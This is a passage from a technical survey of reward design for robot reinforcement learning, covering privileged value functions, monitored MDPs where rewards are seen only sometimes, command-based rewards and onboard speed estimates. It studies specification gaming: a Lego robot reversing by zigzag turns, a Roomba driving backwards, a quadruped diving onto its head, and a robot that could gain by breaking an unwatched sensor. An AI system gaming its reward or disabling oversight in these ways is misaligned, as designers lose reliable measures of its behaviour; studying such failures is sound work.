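Here z is the policy's input, including any memory, and A is the advantage computed from the privileged value functions. The constant β controls how strongly the weights favour actions with a higher advantage. An action with an advantage of β counts 2.7 times as much as one with an advantage of zero. Training starts from recorded demonstrations, and in some tasks it continues with the robot's own attempts.

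The formula tends to favour risky actions. Suppose β = 1 and an action has an advantage of +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on something the policy cannot see. Its average weight is 1.54. An action whose advantage is always 0.3 is better on average but gets a weight of only 1.35. This happens because Hu and colleagues derive the weights by first finding the best policy that could see the state, then fitting a policy without that input to it. Solving directly for the best policy without that input, under the same limit on how far it may change, would put the average advantage into the exponential. The bootstrapping error is a stronger argument for privileged value functions than this derivation.

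### Learning to look before acting

Privileged value functions can lead a robot to gather information even when the reward has no term for it. In one of the simulated tasks, an arm with a narrow wrist camera has to find and lift a cube. It receives a reward of 1 for lifting the cube more than 7 cm and 0 otherwise. Suppose its current policy succeeds 90% of the time when the cube is in view and 50% of the time when it is not. Moving the camera to bring the cube into view then raises the value from about 0.5 to about 0.9, although the cube has not moved. This camera movement has a positive advantage, so training reinforces it.

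In the experiment, the arm learned to scan the workspace and succeeded nearly every time. Two other ways of using the cube's position did worse:

- *Distillation* first trains a teacher that knows where the cube is, and then trains a student to copy it from camera images. The teacher had no reason to look around, so the student never learned to. It went to the middle of the workspace, missed cubes in the corners and levelled off at 80%.
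- Another method gave the policy itself limited access to the cube's position and charged it for using that access. Its performance collapsed when the position was no longer available.

The blind candy task tested the idea on a physical arm. After practice on the robot, the policy trained with privileged value functions picked up the candy in 89% of trials, compared with 55% for the same algorithm without privileged input and 41% for plain imitation of successful demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a script that succeeded about one time in five. When the candy slipped out, the best policy tried again at the original location.

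Hu and colleagues also trained a larger arm to find a toy pineapple or duck among shelves and cabinets, using a wrist camera. When a detector had spotted the toy in two consecutive checks, π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, took over to grasp it. For training, an object detector outlined the toy in each recorded wrist image, and a program computed

reward = 0.5 × (closeness) + 0.3 × (size) + 10 × (overlap)

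Closeness measures how near the toy is to a target region in the image, and size measures how large it appears. Neither can exceed 1. Overlap is 1 if the toy's outline overlaps the target region by more than 10%, and 0 otherwise. It can contribute more than twelve times as much to the reward as the other two terms together. The privileged information here was the toy's outline, which came from the same camera that the policy used.

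Each cell in the table gives the search score in per cent, the percentage of successful grasps, and the mean number of steps needed to find and approach the toy. Spotting the toy, approaching it and keeping it in view each count for a third of the search score.

| Task | Privileged value functions | Same method without them | Hand-written search of every hiding place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, pineapple | 92 / 44 / 37 | 80 / 0 / 34 | 64 / 44 / 105 |
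| Bookshelf, duck | 81 / 44 / 27 | 63 / 17 / 30 | 96 / 22 / 107 |
| Shelf and cabinet | 78 / 40 / 46 | 52 / 10 / 38 | 53 / 45 / 183 |
| Two shelves and cabinet | 73 / 50 / 43 | 33 / 40 / 67 | 78 / 30 / 297 |

Privileged value functions improved the search score and the grasp rate on all four tasks, although the difference in grasp rate in the last row (50% versus 40%) could be due to chance. The hand-written search had a higher search score on two tasks, but it took three to seven times as many steps. On its own, π₀ scored only 11% at searching for the pineapple. The last row used 50 demonstrations from one expert. With 195 demonstrations of mixed quality from four operators, the search score fell from 73% to 55% and the grasp rate from 50% to 20%.

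Rewards computed in a laboratory can also be wrong. The toy was out of view at the start of every run, so Hu and colleagues treated a high reward early in a run as a sign that the detector had marked the wrong thing. By this test, 69% of the duck demonstrations and 3% of the pineapple demonstrations contained false rewards. The duck policy still reached a search score of 81%. One likely reason is that all the training for these search tasks used recorded demonstrations, so the arm could not try out actions that triggered false detections, as it could have through trial and error.

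A lost mobile robot might similarly learn to drive to a wall or a landmark to find out where it is. The experiments did not test this, because they all used robot arms.

### When the reward is visible only in some places or at a price

Some robots can see their true reward part of the time, for example while they are inside a tracked room or while someone is measuring their progress. In the monitored Markov decision process, the *monitor* that returns either the true reward or a blank has its own states, actions and rewards, and the rewards are often costs. The robot's goal is to maximise

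E[Σ γᵗ (environment reward + monitor reward)]

The environment reward counts in this sum even when the robot cannot observe it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The robot receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had seen it.

Recording a missing reward as zero can teach the robot the wrong behavior in two ways. If a good action earns nothing unless the robot is being watched, the robot keeps giving up reward to be watched, as the plant-watering robot did. If a bad action carries no penalty when nobody is watching, the robot can raise its score by hiding or breaking the sensor. Suppose a robot in a tracked room loses 0.1 per step until it reaches a target. Early in training it rarely gets there, so with γ = 0.99 its return inside the room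 is close to −10. If the program records zero for every step outside the room, the robot gets a higher return by leaving.

Discarding the blanks is not enough either, because the robot may never go where it could see the reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows this with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The robot starts next to the small coin. Pressing a button turns on a monitor, which makes the coins' rewards visible but penalizes the robot on every step. With the monitor off, the robot still earns the coins' rewards but sees only blanks. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pressing the button.

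*Optimism*, a popular exploration method, starts every estimate too high and lowers it when the robot observes smaller rewards. Suppose the coins are worth 0.1 and 1, the large coin is five moves away, and the robot's initial estimate for each is 10. If the robot can see its rewards, it takes the small coin, lowers that estimate to 0.1 and then tries the large one. With the monitor off, no reward corrects the estimate. The small coin's estimated value stays at 10, while the large coin's is 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6, because it is farther away. By these estimates, pressing the button would only add a penalty, so the robot collects the small coin forever. Predicting the missing rewards with a model does not solve this, because the model has no data about the coins until the robot presses the button.

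The 2024 algorithm of Parisi and colleagues separates exploring from earning reward. It counts how often the robot has tried each action in each state. At step t it finds the least-tried combination, with count N. If log t / N is above a threshold, the robot goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action it currently rates highest. With a threshold of 1, the target is about 9 tries of every combination by step 10,000 and 14 by step 1,000,000, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the time. To reach each combination, the robot uses a separate value function whose only reward is for arriving, and it can always see this reward. Pressing the button is one of the combinations, so the robot eventually tries it despite the penalty.

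Parisi and colleagues tested the algorithm on small grid worlds with several kinds of monitor, with 100 runs for each combination. The algorithm was the only one of six methods to find the best policy in the great majority of runs on every combination. Hiding half of the non-zero rewards at random was enough to make plain optimism fail.

The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) learns a model of both the environment and the monitor. It alternates between runs aimed at revealing unseen rewards and runs aimed at scoring well. It beat the 2024 algorithm on 43 of 48 benchmarks and matched it on the other five. It also learned its intended policy when the button revealed rewards only 5% of the time, although more slowly. The paper's upper bound on the number of poor steps is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing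 a reward, so at 5% the bound is 20 times as high as when rewards are always visible. In the 5% test, giving the algorithm advance information about how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps by 30% on average. A laboratory could supply this information because it knows which parts of the room its cameras cover.

No algorithm can guarantee the best policy if even some rewards are never visible. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a robot that can go up to gold bars, right to a snake, or left to an outcome it will never see. That outcome could be another snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. After enough failed attempts to see it, the algorithm treats its reward as the worst possible and takes the gold. The same rule could keep a robot from ever leaving its tracked room, because every reward outside would count as the worst possible.

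The alternative is to assume that hidden rewards follow the same pattern as visible ones. In another plant-watering test by Mohammedalamen and Bowling, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of a room. A model trained on those rewards predicted rewards in the right half just as well, and the robot watered plants on both sides. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, with a hidden penalty of 1 for watering one. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though they looked different in its input.

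A more cautious version trained 500 reward models from different random starting points, then repeatedly drew ten of them and improved the policy against the worst one or the worst five. The original policy had watered one unfamiliar type of plant four times per run on average. The cautious policies watered it about a fifth as often, and they watered ordinary plants slightly more than the original policy did. This works only if the models disagree about the unfamiliar case, because if they all make the same mistake, the worst of the ten is wrong too.

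All of these tests used grid worlds in which the robot could observe its position. The 2024 and 2025 algorithms also count visits to each state, which requires knowing the state. Parisi and colleagues note in the original paper that hidden rewards and hidden states can occur together. A mobile robot that relies on a room's tracking system faces this combination when it leaves the room, because it loses both its reward and its position.

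## Rewarding the robot's own commands

Outside a tracked room, a robot still has a complete record of its own commands. A program can score them without noise or drift, so learning can continue wherever the robot goes.

Rewarding only "forward" commands does not teach a robot to follow a line. The policy with the highest return commands "forward" on every step, regardless of the sensor readings, so the line follower drives off the path at the first bend. Designers therefore add a term that depends on the sensors. In 2004, a Lego robot's reward combined both terms after the sensor term alone had failed.

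### The Mindstorms line follower

Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether Lego's programmable robot kits are suitable for teaching the subject. The robot ran the learning algorithm, Sarsa, which keeps an estimated return for each combination of situation and action. After every step, Sarsa moves the estimate for the combination just used towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next combination.

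In *LEGO© MINDSTORMS NXT AND Q-LEARNING*, Martínez-Tenor, Fernández-Madrigal and Cruz-Martín describe two tasks that Vamplew tried, with differing results. One used a walking robot with four legs, two motors and a light sensor pointing at a floor shaded in a gradient of grey, so a change in brightness showed that the robot had moved. The other used a line-following robot with four wheels and two light sensors. A plain line looks the same along its whole length, so these sensors could show whether the robot was on the path but not how far along it was. That ruled out a reward based on position, so the robot earned its reward for staying on the path.

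The robot could drive forward, turn left or turn right. Because it had no reverse action, Vamplew expected the trained robot to drive forward and follow the bends. Instead, it learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, a behavior recorded in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases. The zigzag was slow, but it let the robot travel the first straight stretch repeatedly without risking a bend, where it might have lost the path.

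Turns can add up to backward motion if the robot makes each one by running the wheels on one side backwards while the other side stands still. If the moving side rolls back 2 cm, then by the odometry formulas the robot's centre moves back 1 cm and its heading changes. The opposite turn moves the centre back another centimetre and restores the heading, so each pair of turns takes the robot about 2 cm straight back.

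Other ways of turning would have changed the exploit. If the two sides ran in opposite directions, the centre would stay in place and alternating turns would only rock the robot on the spot. If one side rolled forward while the other stood still, each pair of turns would advance the robot by 2 cm, so alternating turns would become a slow way to follow the path. This last design needs no extra sensor, but a robot that can only roll forward cannot back out of a corner.

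The remedy for the Mindstorms robot was an additional reward for the forward action.

### How large the bonus has to be

These numbers are illustrative, not measurements from the Lego robot. A path-following policy keeps the robot on the path 90% of the time and commands "forward" 80% of the time. A shuttling policy always keeps it on the path but commands "forward" only 20% of the time. Each step on the path earns 1, and each "forward" earns a bonus b. A third policy drives the robot into an obstacle on the path and keeps pushing against it.

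| Policy | Average reward per step | With b = 0.1 | With b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the path | 0.9 + 0.8b | 0.98 | 1.30 |
| Shuttles on the first straight | 1 + 0.2b | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Pushes against an obstacle | 1 + b | 1.10 | 1.50 |

Following the path earns more than shuttling if 0.9 + 0.8b > 1 + 0.2b, which means that b must exceed 1/6.

This threshold depends on how fast the robot can move backward and how well it follows the path. If zigzagging takes it backward at a quarter of its forward speed, it needs four steps to undo each forward one, so it commands "forward" 20% of the time. If it could move backward as fast as forward, it would command "forward" half the time, and the threshold would rise to 1/3. The threshold is also higher early in training, when the robot follows the path badly. If it is on the path only 70% of the time, for example, the bonus must exceed 1/2.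 A designer who calculates the bonus from the performance of a fully trained path follower may therefore set it too low for the robot to learn to follow the path.

The bonus can also be too high. A robot that drives straight across the floor earns b per step, which is more than it would earn by following the path if b exceeds 4.5. Ending the run when the robot leaves the path removes that option.

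Ending the run does not solve the problem of the obstacle. The jammed robot is on the path and commanding "forward" on every step, so it earns more than both other policies for every positive b. It earns 0.1 + 0.2b more per step than the path follower, so raising the bonus widens its lead. Rewarding only the steps on which the robot is on the path *and* commands "forward" does not help, because the jammed robot meets both conditions on every step.

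One refinement is to penalize turns that move the robot backwards. If "forward" earns b and each turn loses b/4, the shuttling robot's bonuses and penalties cancel, and the threshold for following the path falls from 0.17 to 0.13. The penalty has to match the distance that a turn actually moves the robot. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a simulated bicycle from 1998 that was rewarded for progress towards a goal but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

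Preventing the jam requires information from outside the commands. If the reward subtracts a penalty c for each step the bumper is pressed, the jammed robot earns 1 + b − c per step, which is less than the path follower earns when c exceeds 0.1 + 0.2b. With b = 0.5, the penalty must exceed 0.2. But if the robot can jam in even one position where the obstacle misses the bumper, it can stay there and collect the full 1 + b.

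### Rewards for turning the wheels

Martínez-Tenor and colleagues met this problem on a physical Lego NXT robot that had to learn to wander round a 70 cm square enclosure. It had two driven wheels, two contact sensors at the front and four actions: stop, left, right and forward. At first the reward came from the wheel encoders and increased with the angle both wheels turned forward. The encoders measure wheel motion rather than commands, but the two differ little on a robot whose wheels keep turning when something blocks it.

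The researchers intended a collision to stop the wheels and so cut off the reward. In preliminary tests, however, the wheels were very likely to keep turning and slide on the floor after the robot hit a fixed obstacle, and the robot went on earning. The researchers then cancelled the encoder reward during contact and added penalties:

- 1 for moving forward without a collision
- 0.1 for turning without a collision
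- −0.2 if one bumper is pressed
- −0.7 if both bumpers are pressed

With these values, the robot learned to drive forward when nothing touched it, to turn right after a contact on the left, and left after a contact on the right. In a second version of the task, the robot also had an ultrasonic distance sensor. It reached the best policy after 133 seconds on average, with runs ranging from 32 to 289 seconds.

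The low reward for turning matters as much as the penalties. Suppose a wandering robot repeats a cycle of five unobstructed forward steps, one head-on collision and two turns. It earns an average reward of about 0.56 per step, while a robot that spins on the spot earns 0.1. If each turn earned more than about 0.72, spinning on the spot would earn more than wandering.

The robot's two contact sensors were both at the front, which was enough because it could not reverse. Front sensors were not enough for a Roomba whose owner connected it to a neural network, rewarded speed and discouraged bumper hits. According to the owner's post, which *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes, the Roomba learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on the back. The post is only an anecdote, but the incentive is easy to verify, since speed earned the same reward in both directions and collisions were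 penalized only when the Roomba drove forwards.

Evolutionary robotics had tried a more careful formula ten years before the Mindstorms robot. This field creates many controllers at random, gives each a *fitness* score for a whole run, and makes the next generation from altered copies and mixtures of the best ones. Fitness therefore plays the part of a return. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, wanted a robot that explored and avoided walls, and they wanted it to score itself without outside equipment. They used

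fitness = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. All three range from 0 to 1. Floreano and Mondada computed them from measurements on the robot, not from its commands.

A robot driving straight at full speed with nothing nearby scores 1. If it spins on the spot at full speed, Δv is 1 and the score is 0. With one wheel at full speed and the other stopped, V and Δv are both 0.5 and the score is 0.15. Because of the square root, even slight turning with a Δv of 0.01 lowers the score by 10%. A robot that pushes against a wall with both wheels spinning has the best possible values of V and Δv, but i is close to 1, so the score is close to 0.

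The robot, a Khepera, was 55 mm across and had six infrared proximity sensors on one side and two on the other. It drove in a ring-shaped corridor 8 to 12 cm wide. Each of the 80 controllers in a generation ran for 24 seconds. Between runs the robot moved at random for 5 seconds, so that one controller's good final position did not help the next. A generation took about 39 minutes, and 100 generations about 65 hours.

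In the first generations, most controllers turned on the spot. The best ones drove straight at about 2 mm per second, so slowly that they covered less than 5 cm in a run and might never meet a wall. By about the 50th generation, the best controllers drove smooth, complete laps without touching the walls. Later generations became faster, but the best speed levelled off at 48 mm per second, although the motors could reach 80. The sensors and motors updated every 300 milliseconds, so at 80 mm per second the robot would have covered 24 mm between updates, in a corridor with as little as 25 mm of free space in total.

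The formula scores both directions of travel equally, yet in every experiment the Khepera came to drive with its six-sensor side in front. Controllers that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners or miss a collision at the side, and they soon disappeared from the population. The Roomba's owner used a similar reward, but the Roomba came to drive backwards. This may be because getting stuck lowered the Khepera's fitness, whereas the Roomba's rear collisions did not register.

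The fitness formula doesn't measure exploration. This hardly matters in a ring-shaped corridor, where a robot can keep driving fast and fairly straight only by completing laps. In an open room, it could drive in circles instead. With wheels about 5 cm apart, a robot driving a circle 1 m across at 48 mm per second has a Δv of about 0.03. Without ever having to approach a wall, it gets 83% of the score it would get for driving straight at the same speed.

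### Throttle rewards for small cars

The throttle is the obvious command to reward in a model car, but it can be an unreliable measure of speed. The Donkey Car, an open-source self-driving car about a tenth of full size, has a camera and a small onboard computer. The version in *Combating the effects of speed and delays in end-to-end self-driving* (2023) has no wheel encoders or other way to measure speed. Throttle could not stand in for speed, because the same setting gave different speeds as the car heated up and its batteries drained. The researchers instead defined speed by lap time, and the operator steadily raised the throttle to keep lap times stable.

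*Learning to Drive (L2D) as a Low-Cost Benchmark for Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists surface friction, battery voltage and temperature as influences on speed. It adds a tracking camera, which estimates its own motion, to the Donkey Car.

Suppose a designer omits the extra camera and rewards each step on the track with 1 + w × throttle. The run ends when the car leaves the track. When the battery is low, each throttle setting produces a lower speed and is safer in the bends, so training favours higher settings. After a battery change, the same policy drives too fast. A single camera image does not show the car's speed, so the policy may be unable to detect that the car is going faster.

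The weight w also has to balance speed against crashes. Suppose that γ = 0.99, the car takes 20 steps per second, and a cautious car holds the throttle at 0.3 and never leaves the track, while a fast one holds it at 0.6 and eventually crashes. The fast car has the higher return if it lasts more than about 8 seconds with w = 1, or about 18 seconds with w = 0.1. A crash penalty can reverse this ranking, but discounting reduces the penalty's effect. If w = 1 and the fast car crashes after 10 seconds, the penalty must be at least 64, as much as the fast car earns in 40 steps. A reward for measured speed would need the same balance.

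Some of the Lego robot's exploits are impossible for such a car. The 2023 car needs a circle nearly 140 cm across to turn round, and the tracks in the 2020 experiments were only twice as wide as the car, so on such a track the car cannot collect throttle reward by driving in circles. But it can still get stuck against a barrier within the track, where full throttle earns the maximum reward and the run never ends.

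In a simulator the true speed is available, so there is no need to reward the throttle. *On the use of Deep Autoencoders for Efficient Embedded Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained a simulated Donkey Car to drive fast while staying on the track, and gives its reward as

1 − (|distance from the centre line| / largest distance) × speed

As written, this formula gives a parked car the maximum reward of 1 on every step, and driving can only lower it. The intended formula was probably (1 − |distance| / largest distance) × speed, which gives a parked car no reward. A designer can catch a misplaced bracket like this by calculating a parked car's reward by hand.

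### Penalties on effort and jerky commands

Designers also use commands to discourage behaviour. An *effort penalty* grows with the size of the commands, and a *jerk penalty* grows with the change from one command to the next. With a command a, the previous command a′ and weights c₁ and c₂, a typical combination is

reward = progress − c₁a² − c₂(a − a′)²

Penalties on the robot's commands have an advantage over a bonus for commanding "forward": a designer who wants smooth commands, to spare the gears, can score smoothness directly, without sensing error. These penalties are less reliable as a measure of energy use. An electric motor stalled against an obstacle draws far more current than one turning freely on the same command, so a penalty computed from the command alone understates the energy a stalled motor uses.

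Neither penalty gives the robot a reason to move. Even if the reward includes a term for progress, the robot can learn to stand still if the penalty is too large early in training. Suppose a skilled gait gains 1 unit of progress per step, a beginner's flailing gains 0.1, and both use the same effort. If the penalty for that effort is 0.2, the skilled gait earns 0.8, flailing earns −0.1 and standing still earns 0, so the robot may stop moving before it finds the gait. A designer can avoid this by starting with a penalty below 0.1 and raising it once the robot walks.

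A jerk penalty might remedy the Mindstorms zigzag. Suppose each change of command lowers the reward by k, and there is no bonus for "forward". In the illustrative case, the shuttling robot alternates turns, so it changes its command on about 80% of steps. The path follower makes single corrections between forward commands, and each correction involves two changes, so it changes its command on about 40% of steps. Following the path then gets more reward if 0.9 − 0.4k > 1 − 0.8k, or k > 1/4.

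The shuttling robot can reduce its penalty by holding each turn for two steps. This halves its command changes to about 40%, the same as the path follower's, so no value of k then favours following the path. The longer swings might carry the robot off the line, depending on its width and the spacing of its sensors. A robot pushing against an obstacle never changes its command, so it receives no penalty.

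### When a reward for commands is reasonable

Rewarding commands is reasonable when the commands reliably cause the motion, something other than the commands detects obstacles, and forward motion is the goal.

Commands have to be reliable for every behaviour the robot might learn. A shortfall in movement that is the same everywhere does little harm, but if "forward" works on carpet and not on a polished floor, the robot earns as much reward for spinning its wheels on the floor as for crossing the carpet. The direction of travel needs checking too. Martínez-Tenor and colleagues found that "forward" usually took their robot slightly to the right, and more so as the battery ran down. They suggest this is one reason most of the policies in their later tasks circled the enclosure clockwise. The drift did no harm in a wandering task, but a robot on a narrow path would have to keep correcting its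 course.

Obstacle detection has to cover every direction the robot can move in, including those it can reach only through a sequence of commands. It also has to detect when the robot is stuck without pressing a bumper, such as when a wheel catches on the edge of a rug. Knowledge of the track can help. If the path bends at least once every metre, for example, the program could stop giving reward after 200 consecutive "forward" commands (20 seconds). But a jammed robot that inserted one turn every 199 steps would keep almost all of its reward. The designer can script that behaviour and compute its score before training begins.

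The last condition depends on the surroundings as well as the task. On a narrow track or in a ring-shaped corridor, moving forward is progress. If the goal is a particular place, such as a charging station, the number of forward commands doesn't indicate whether the robot is getting closer. A forward bonus above the threshold is a sensible choice for the line follower on a clear, hard floor, but in a furnished room the robot needs an obstacle sensor first.

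## Rewarding motion estimated from onboard sensors

A robot rewarded for issuing "forward" commands gets the same reward whether it advances or pushes against an obstacle. Joint encoders and inertial sensors provide some information about how the body moved, so a program can estimate the robot's speed from them and base the reward on that estimate. This method needs no external equipment, so it works outside the laboratory. But the estimate depends on assumptions about the feet or wheels, and the reward is wrong when those assumptions are false.

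### Speed from the lowest foot

Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues, in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, estimated speed on legged robots without contact sensors. Their program repeats these steps every 25 milliseconds:

1. Read roll and pitch from the inertial sensor, and set up coordinates centred on the body, with a level horizontal plane and a forward axis that points where the robot faces. Yaw is not needed, because walking forward does not depend on compass direction.
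2. Compute each foot's position in these coordinates from the joint angles.
3. Divide the change in each foot's position since the last step by 0.025 seconds. This gives the foot's velocity relative to the body, uᵢ.
4. Pick the lowest foot, and assume that it is on the ground and not slipping.
5. Reverse the sign of that foot's velocity to get the body's velocity, v, as in the leg odometry described earlier.

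The estimate can be positive or negative, so if the robot rocks a foot back and forth and that foot stays lowest throughout, the backward and forward strokes cancel and earn no net reward. To earn reward without moving, the robot has to lift each foot on the forward stroke, as it does when walking. A robot with its belly resting on a block could do this by pedalling its legs in the air, though Hafner and colleagues report no such case.

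The reward for walking is

r_walk = r_torso + 0.5 × r_feet + 0.1 × r_up

- r_torso is the body's estimated velocity in the desired direction.
- r_feet is the average velocity of the feet relative to the ground, uᵢ + v, in the same direction.
- r_up is 1 when the body is level and falls to 0.05 at a tilt of 0.4 radians (23 degrees).

Turning reduces r_torso and r_feet when they are positive, leaving only 5% of their value at 0.5 radians per second. Turning does not change negative values, so the robot cannot shrink a penalty by spinning.

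Over a full stride, each foot returns to the same place relative to the body, so uᵢ averages zero and r_feet averages v. A level robot walking straight therefore earns about 1.5v + 0.1 per step, which is 0.55 at 0.3 m/s and 0.1 at a standstill. For a steady gait, r_feet mainly affects when the robot receives reward, because r_feet is positive while a leg swings forward. Hafner and colleagues found that this term made learning more robust and reduced the amount of practice needed.

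Rewards for other skills are based on the same readings. The reward for turning uses the rate of turn measured by the gyroscope, and the reward for lifting a foot uses that foot's height above the lowest foot. Slip does not affect either measurement.

### One reward on many bodies

Hafner and colleagues tested these rewards on seven simulated robots built from the same modular joints, using the same learning algorithm and settings for all seven. Each episode lasted 20 seconds. They counted the episodes until the robot's average reward passed a threshold, chosen to match a walking speed of about 0.1 m/s, or until learning converged, whichever came first.

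| Simulated robot | Episodes for walking forward | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Six legs | 170 | 0.59 |
| Four legs, spread sideways | 160 | 0.62 |
| Four legs, dog-like | 310 | 0.70 |
| Three legs | 240 | 0.01 |
| Two legs, backward-bending knees | 1,200 | 1.20 |
| Two legs, human-like | 1,120 | 1.45 |
| Two legs, human-like, with arms | 1,100 | 1.44 |

At 0.01 m/s, the three-legged robot covers 20 cm in an episode. The paper does not directly explain this figure, but it describes the body as very hard to control by standard methods because the robot almost inevitably has to use friction. It also counts runs that converged without reaching the threshold, so the 240 episodes may only show when learning levelled off.

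The robot may have hacked the reward by sliding its feet, because the speed estimate assumes that they don't slip. Showing this would require both a high estimated speed and a low true speed, but the paper reports only one speed. If the reported 0.01 m/s is the estimate, the robot received almost no reward for speed and did not hack the reward. The simplest explanation for the low speed is that the robot did not learn to walk.

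The researchers then trained a physical four-legged robot from scratch with the same rewards and settings. In a single run, it learned to walk forward in about 130 episodes, or 40 minutes of practice. The whole experiment took about two hours, partly because someone had to turn the robot round when it ran out of space. The robot walked with a highly symmetric gait and reached about 0.3 m/s, roughly half the speed of the simulated version. In another run, it learned six skills together in 225 episodes, including walking backward and lifting each foot. Learning them separately would have taken 460 episodes.

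Two further simulated tests deliberately challenged the method's assumptions. In one, the ground was made of blocks of random heights, so the lowest foot could hang in a gap between them. The bipeds coped with height differences of up to about 1 cm, the four-legged robot with 4 cm and the six-legged robot with 20 cm. The four-legged robot got stuck on higher blocks, mostly by its hind feet.

In the other test, two bipeds wore skates with unpowered wheels. The program used the measured wheel rotation to track points on the rims, and treated the lowest point as planted, since the lowest point of a rolling wheel is momentarily at rest on the ground. The bipeds learned to skate, stop and turn with about as much practice as they had needed for walking.

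### Combining legs and accelerometers

A *Kalman filter* combines a prediction with a measurement and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, used one to estimate the velocity of an A1, a four-legged robot from the manufacturer Unitree. The filter works in three steps:

1. Predict the new velocity by adding acceleration × time to the old one, using the inertial sensor's orientation reading to find the direction.
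2. When a contact sensor shows that a foot is on the ground, assume that the foot has zero velocity and compute the body's velocity from the leg joints.
3. Correct the prediction: new estimate = prediction + K × (leg velocity − prediction).

The *gain* K is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's and the measurement's variances. Suppose the prediction is 0.40 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the leg measurement is 0.30 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then K = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8, and the new estimate is 0.32 m/s.

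The leg readings stop the accelerometer's drift, and the accelerometer limits the effect of a brief slip but gives little protection against a long one. If K settles at 0.1, the estimate contains 65% of the slip error after ten successive slipping steps and 96% after 30. A standard filter treats leg errors as random noise around zero, but a slipping foot can produce an error in the same direction on every step.

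Compared with motion capture, the robot's orientation and turning rate were very accurate and its velocity was acceptable. Its position drifted over several episodes but was good enough within one. The reward required the robot to imitate a reference movement, such as a recording of a pacing dog:

reward = 0.5 × (joint angles) + 0.05 × (joint speeds) + 0.2 × (foot positions) + 0.15 × (body pose) + 0.1 × (body velocity)

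Each term is higher when the robot matches the reference more closely. The joint-angle term, for instance, is exp(−5 × the sum of squared errors). The first three terms come from joint encoders and carry 75% of the weight, so errors in the estimated position and velocity can affect at most a quarter of the reward. But a robot that copied the leg movements in place would keep most of its reward.

The A1 first learned its movements in simulation and then continued training on real surfaces. On a lawn, it at first made little progress moving forward and tended to trip moving backward. After less than two hours, it paced steadily in both directions. On carpet, a doormat and memory foam, it at first twitched and fell when it tried to sidestep, but it learned to do so on each surface in less than 2.5 hours. The main score in these tests was the return, which came from the same onboard estimates,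 but anyone watching could see that the robot had stopped falling.

Continued training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the reward. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on real robots, which showed that common default settings could make a simulator-trained policy worse. The value function still reflects the simulator, so its estimates are too high for some actions on the real robot, and training then reinforces those actions. Keeping old data and updating the policy only once for every 20 updates of the value function made learning stable on a four-legged robot, a robot arm and a model car. A designer whose robot gets worse on real ground has reason to check the learning algorithm as well as the speed estimate.

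### Target-speed bands and the head-first dive

Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, trained the same type of robot to walk without any simulated practice, using a similar Kalman filter. Their reward pays in full for any forward speed v between a target v_t and twice the target:

- r_v = 1 if v is between v_t and 2v_t
- r_v = 0 if v ≤ −v_t or v ≥ 4v_t
- r_v = 1 − |v − v_t| / (2v_t) otherwise

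The full reward subtracts 0.1 × (yaw rate)² to discourage turning. As printed, the formula drops from 1 to 0.5 just above 2v_t and is negative between 3v_t and 4v_t. The text describes a linear decline to zero, which suggests that the intended formula above 2v_t was 1 − (v − 2v_t) / (2v_t). The two versions are identical up to 2v_t.

Standing still earns 0.5, and moving backward at half the target speed earns 0.25. A robot that starts out moving backward therefore gets more reward for slowing down and even more for inching forward. This helped because the real robot began by shuffling slowly backward. After 5 minutes it inched forward, after 10 it took large but unbalanced steps, and after 15 it walked more cautiously and kept its balance.

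The robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes on each of five surfaces: foam tiles, a memory-foam mattress, a thick layer of bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. The researchers repeated the experiment on the foam tiles four times, and the robot succeeded every time. When someone lifted the robot to move it, the contact sensors showed no feet on the ground and the program set the reward to zero.

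In early experiments, however, the robot had learned to dive onto its head. The program measured forward velocity in the robot's own frame, so when the nose pointed down, part of the fall counted as forward motion. For a downward pitch θ,

measured forward velocity = (horizontal speed) × cos θ + (downward speed) × sin θ

A robot pitched down by 30 degrees and dropping straight down at 1 m/s scores 0.5 m/s for velocity along its body's forward axis, even though it is not advancing. To correct the reward, Smith and colleagues projected the forward velocity onto the ground plane. Projecting the whole velocity vector gives this fall a score of zero, but multiplying only the velocity along the body's axis by the cosine of the pitch angle still gives it 0.43 m/s.

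If the speed band was already in use, standing still would have scored higher than diving. At 20 steps a second, a half-second dive could earn at most 10, while standing still forever would earn a discounted total of 50 with γ = 0.99. But a learning algorithm can still reinforce an exploit early in training if the exploit scores better than what the robot has tried so far.

### Why a low estimate still trained good gaits

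Smith and colleagues found that their filter was much less accurate than a virtual-reality tracker and that its estimates were consistently too low. The robot still learned effective gaits, partly because of the shape of the reward.

Suppose the target is 0.5 m/s and the estimator reports 60% of the true speed. A robot walking at 0.5 m/s then appears to walk at 0.3 m/s and earns 0.8 instead of 1. Its reward keeps rising with true speed up to 0.83 m/s, so the steady bias does little harm beyond pushing the robot to walk faster than the designer asked. An estimator that reads high is worse, because the robot earns the full reward while walking too slowly.

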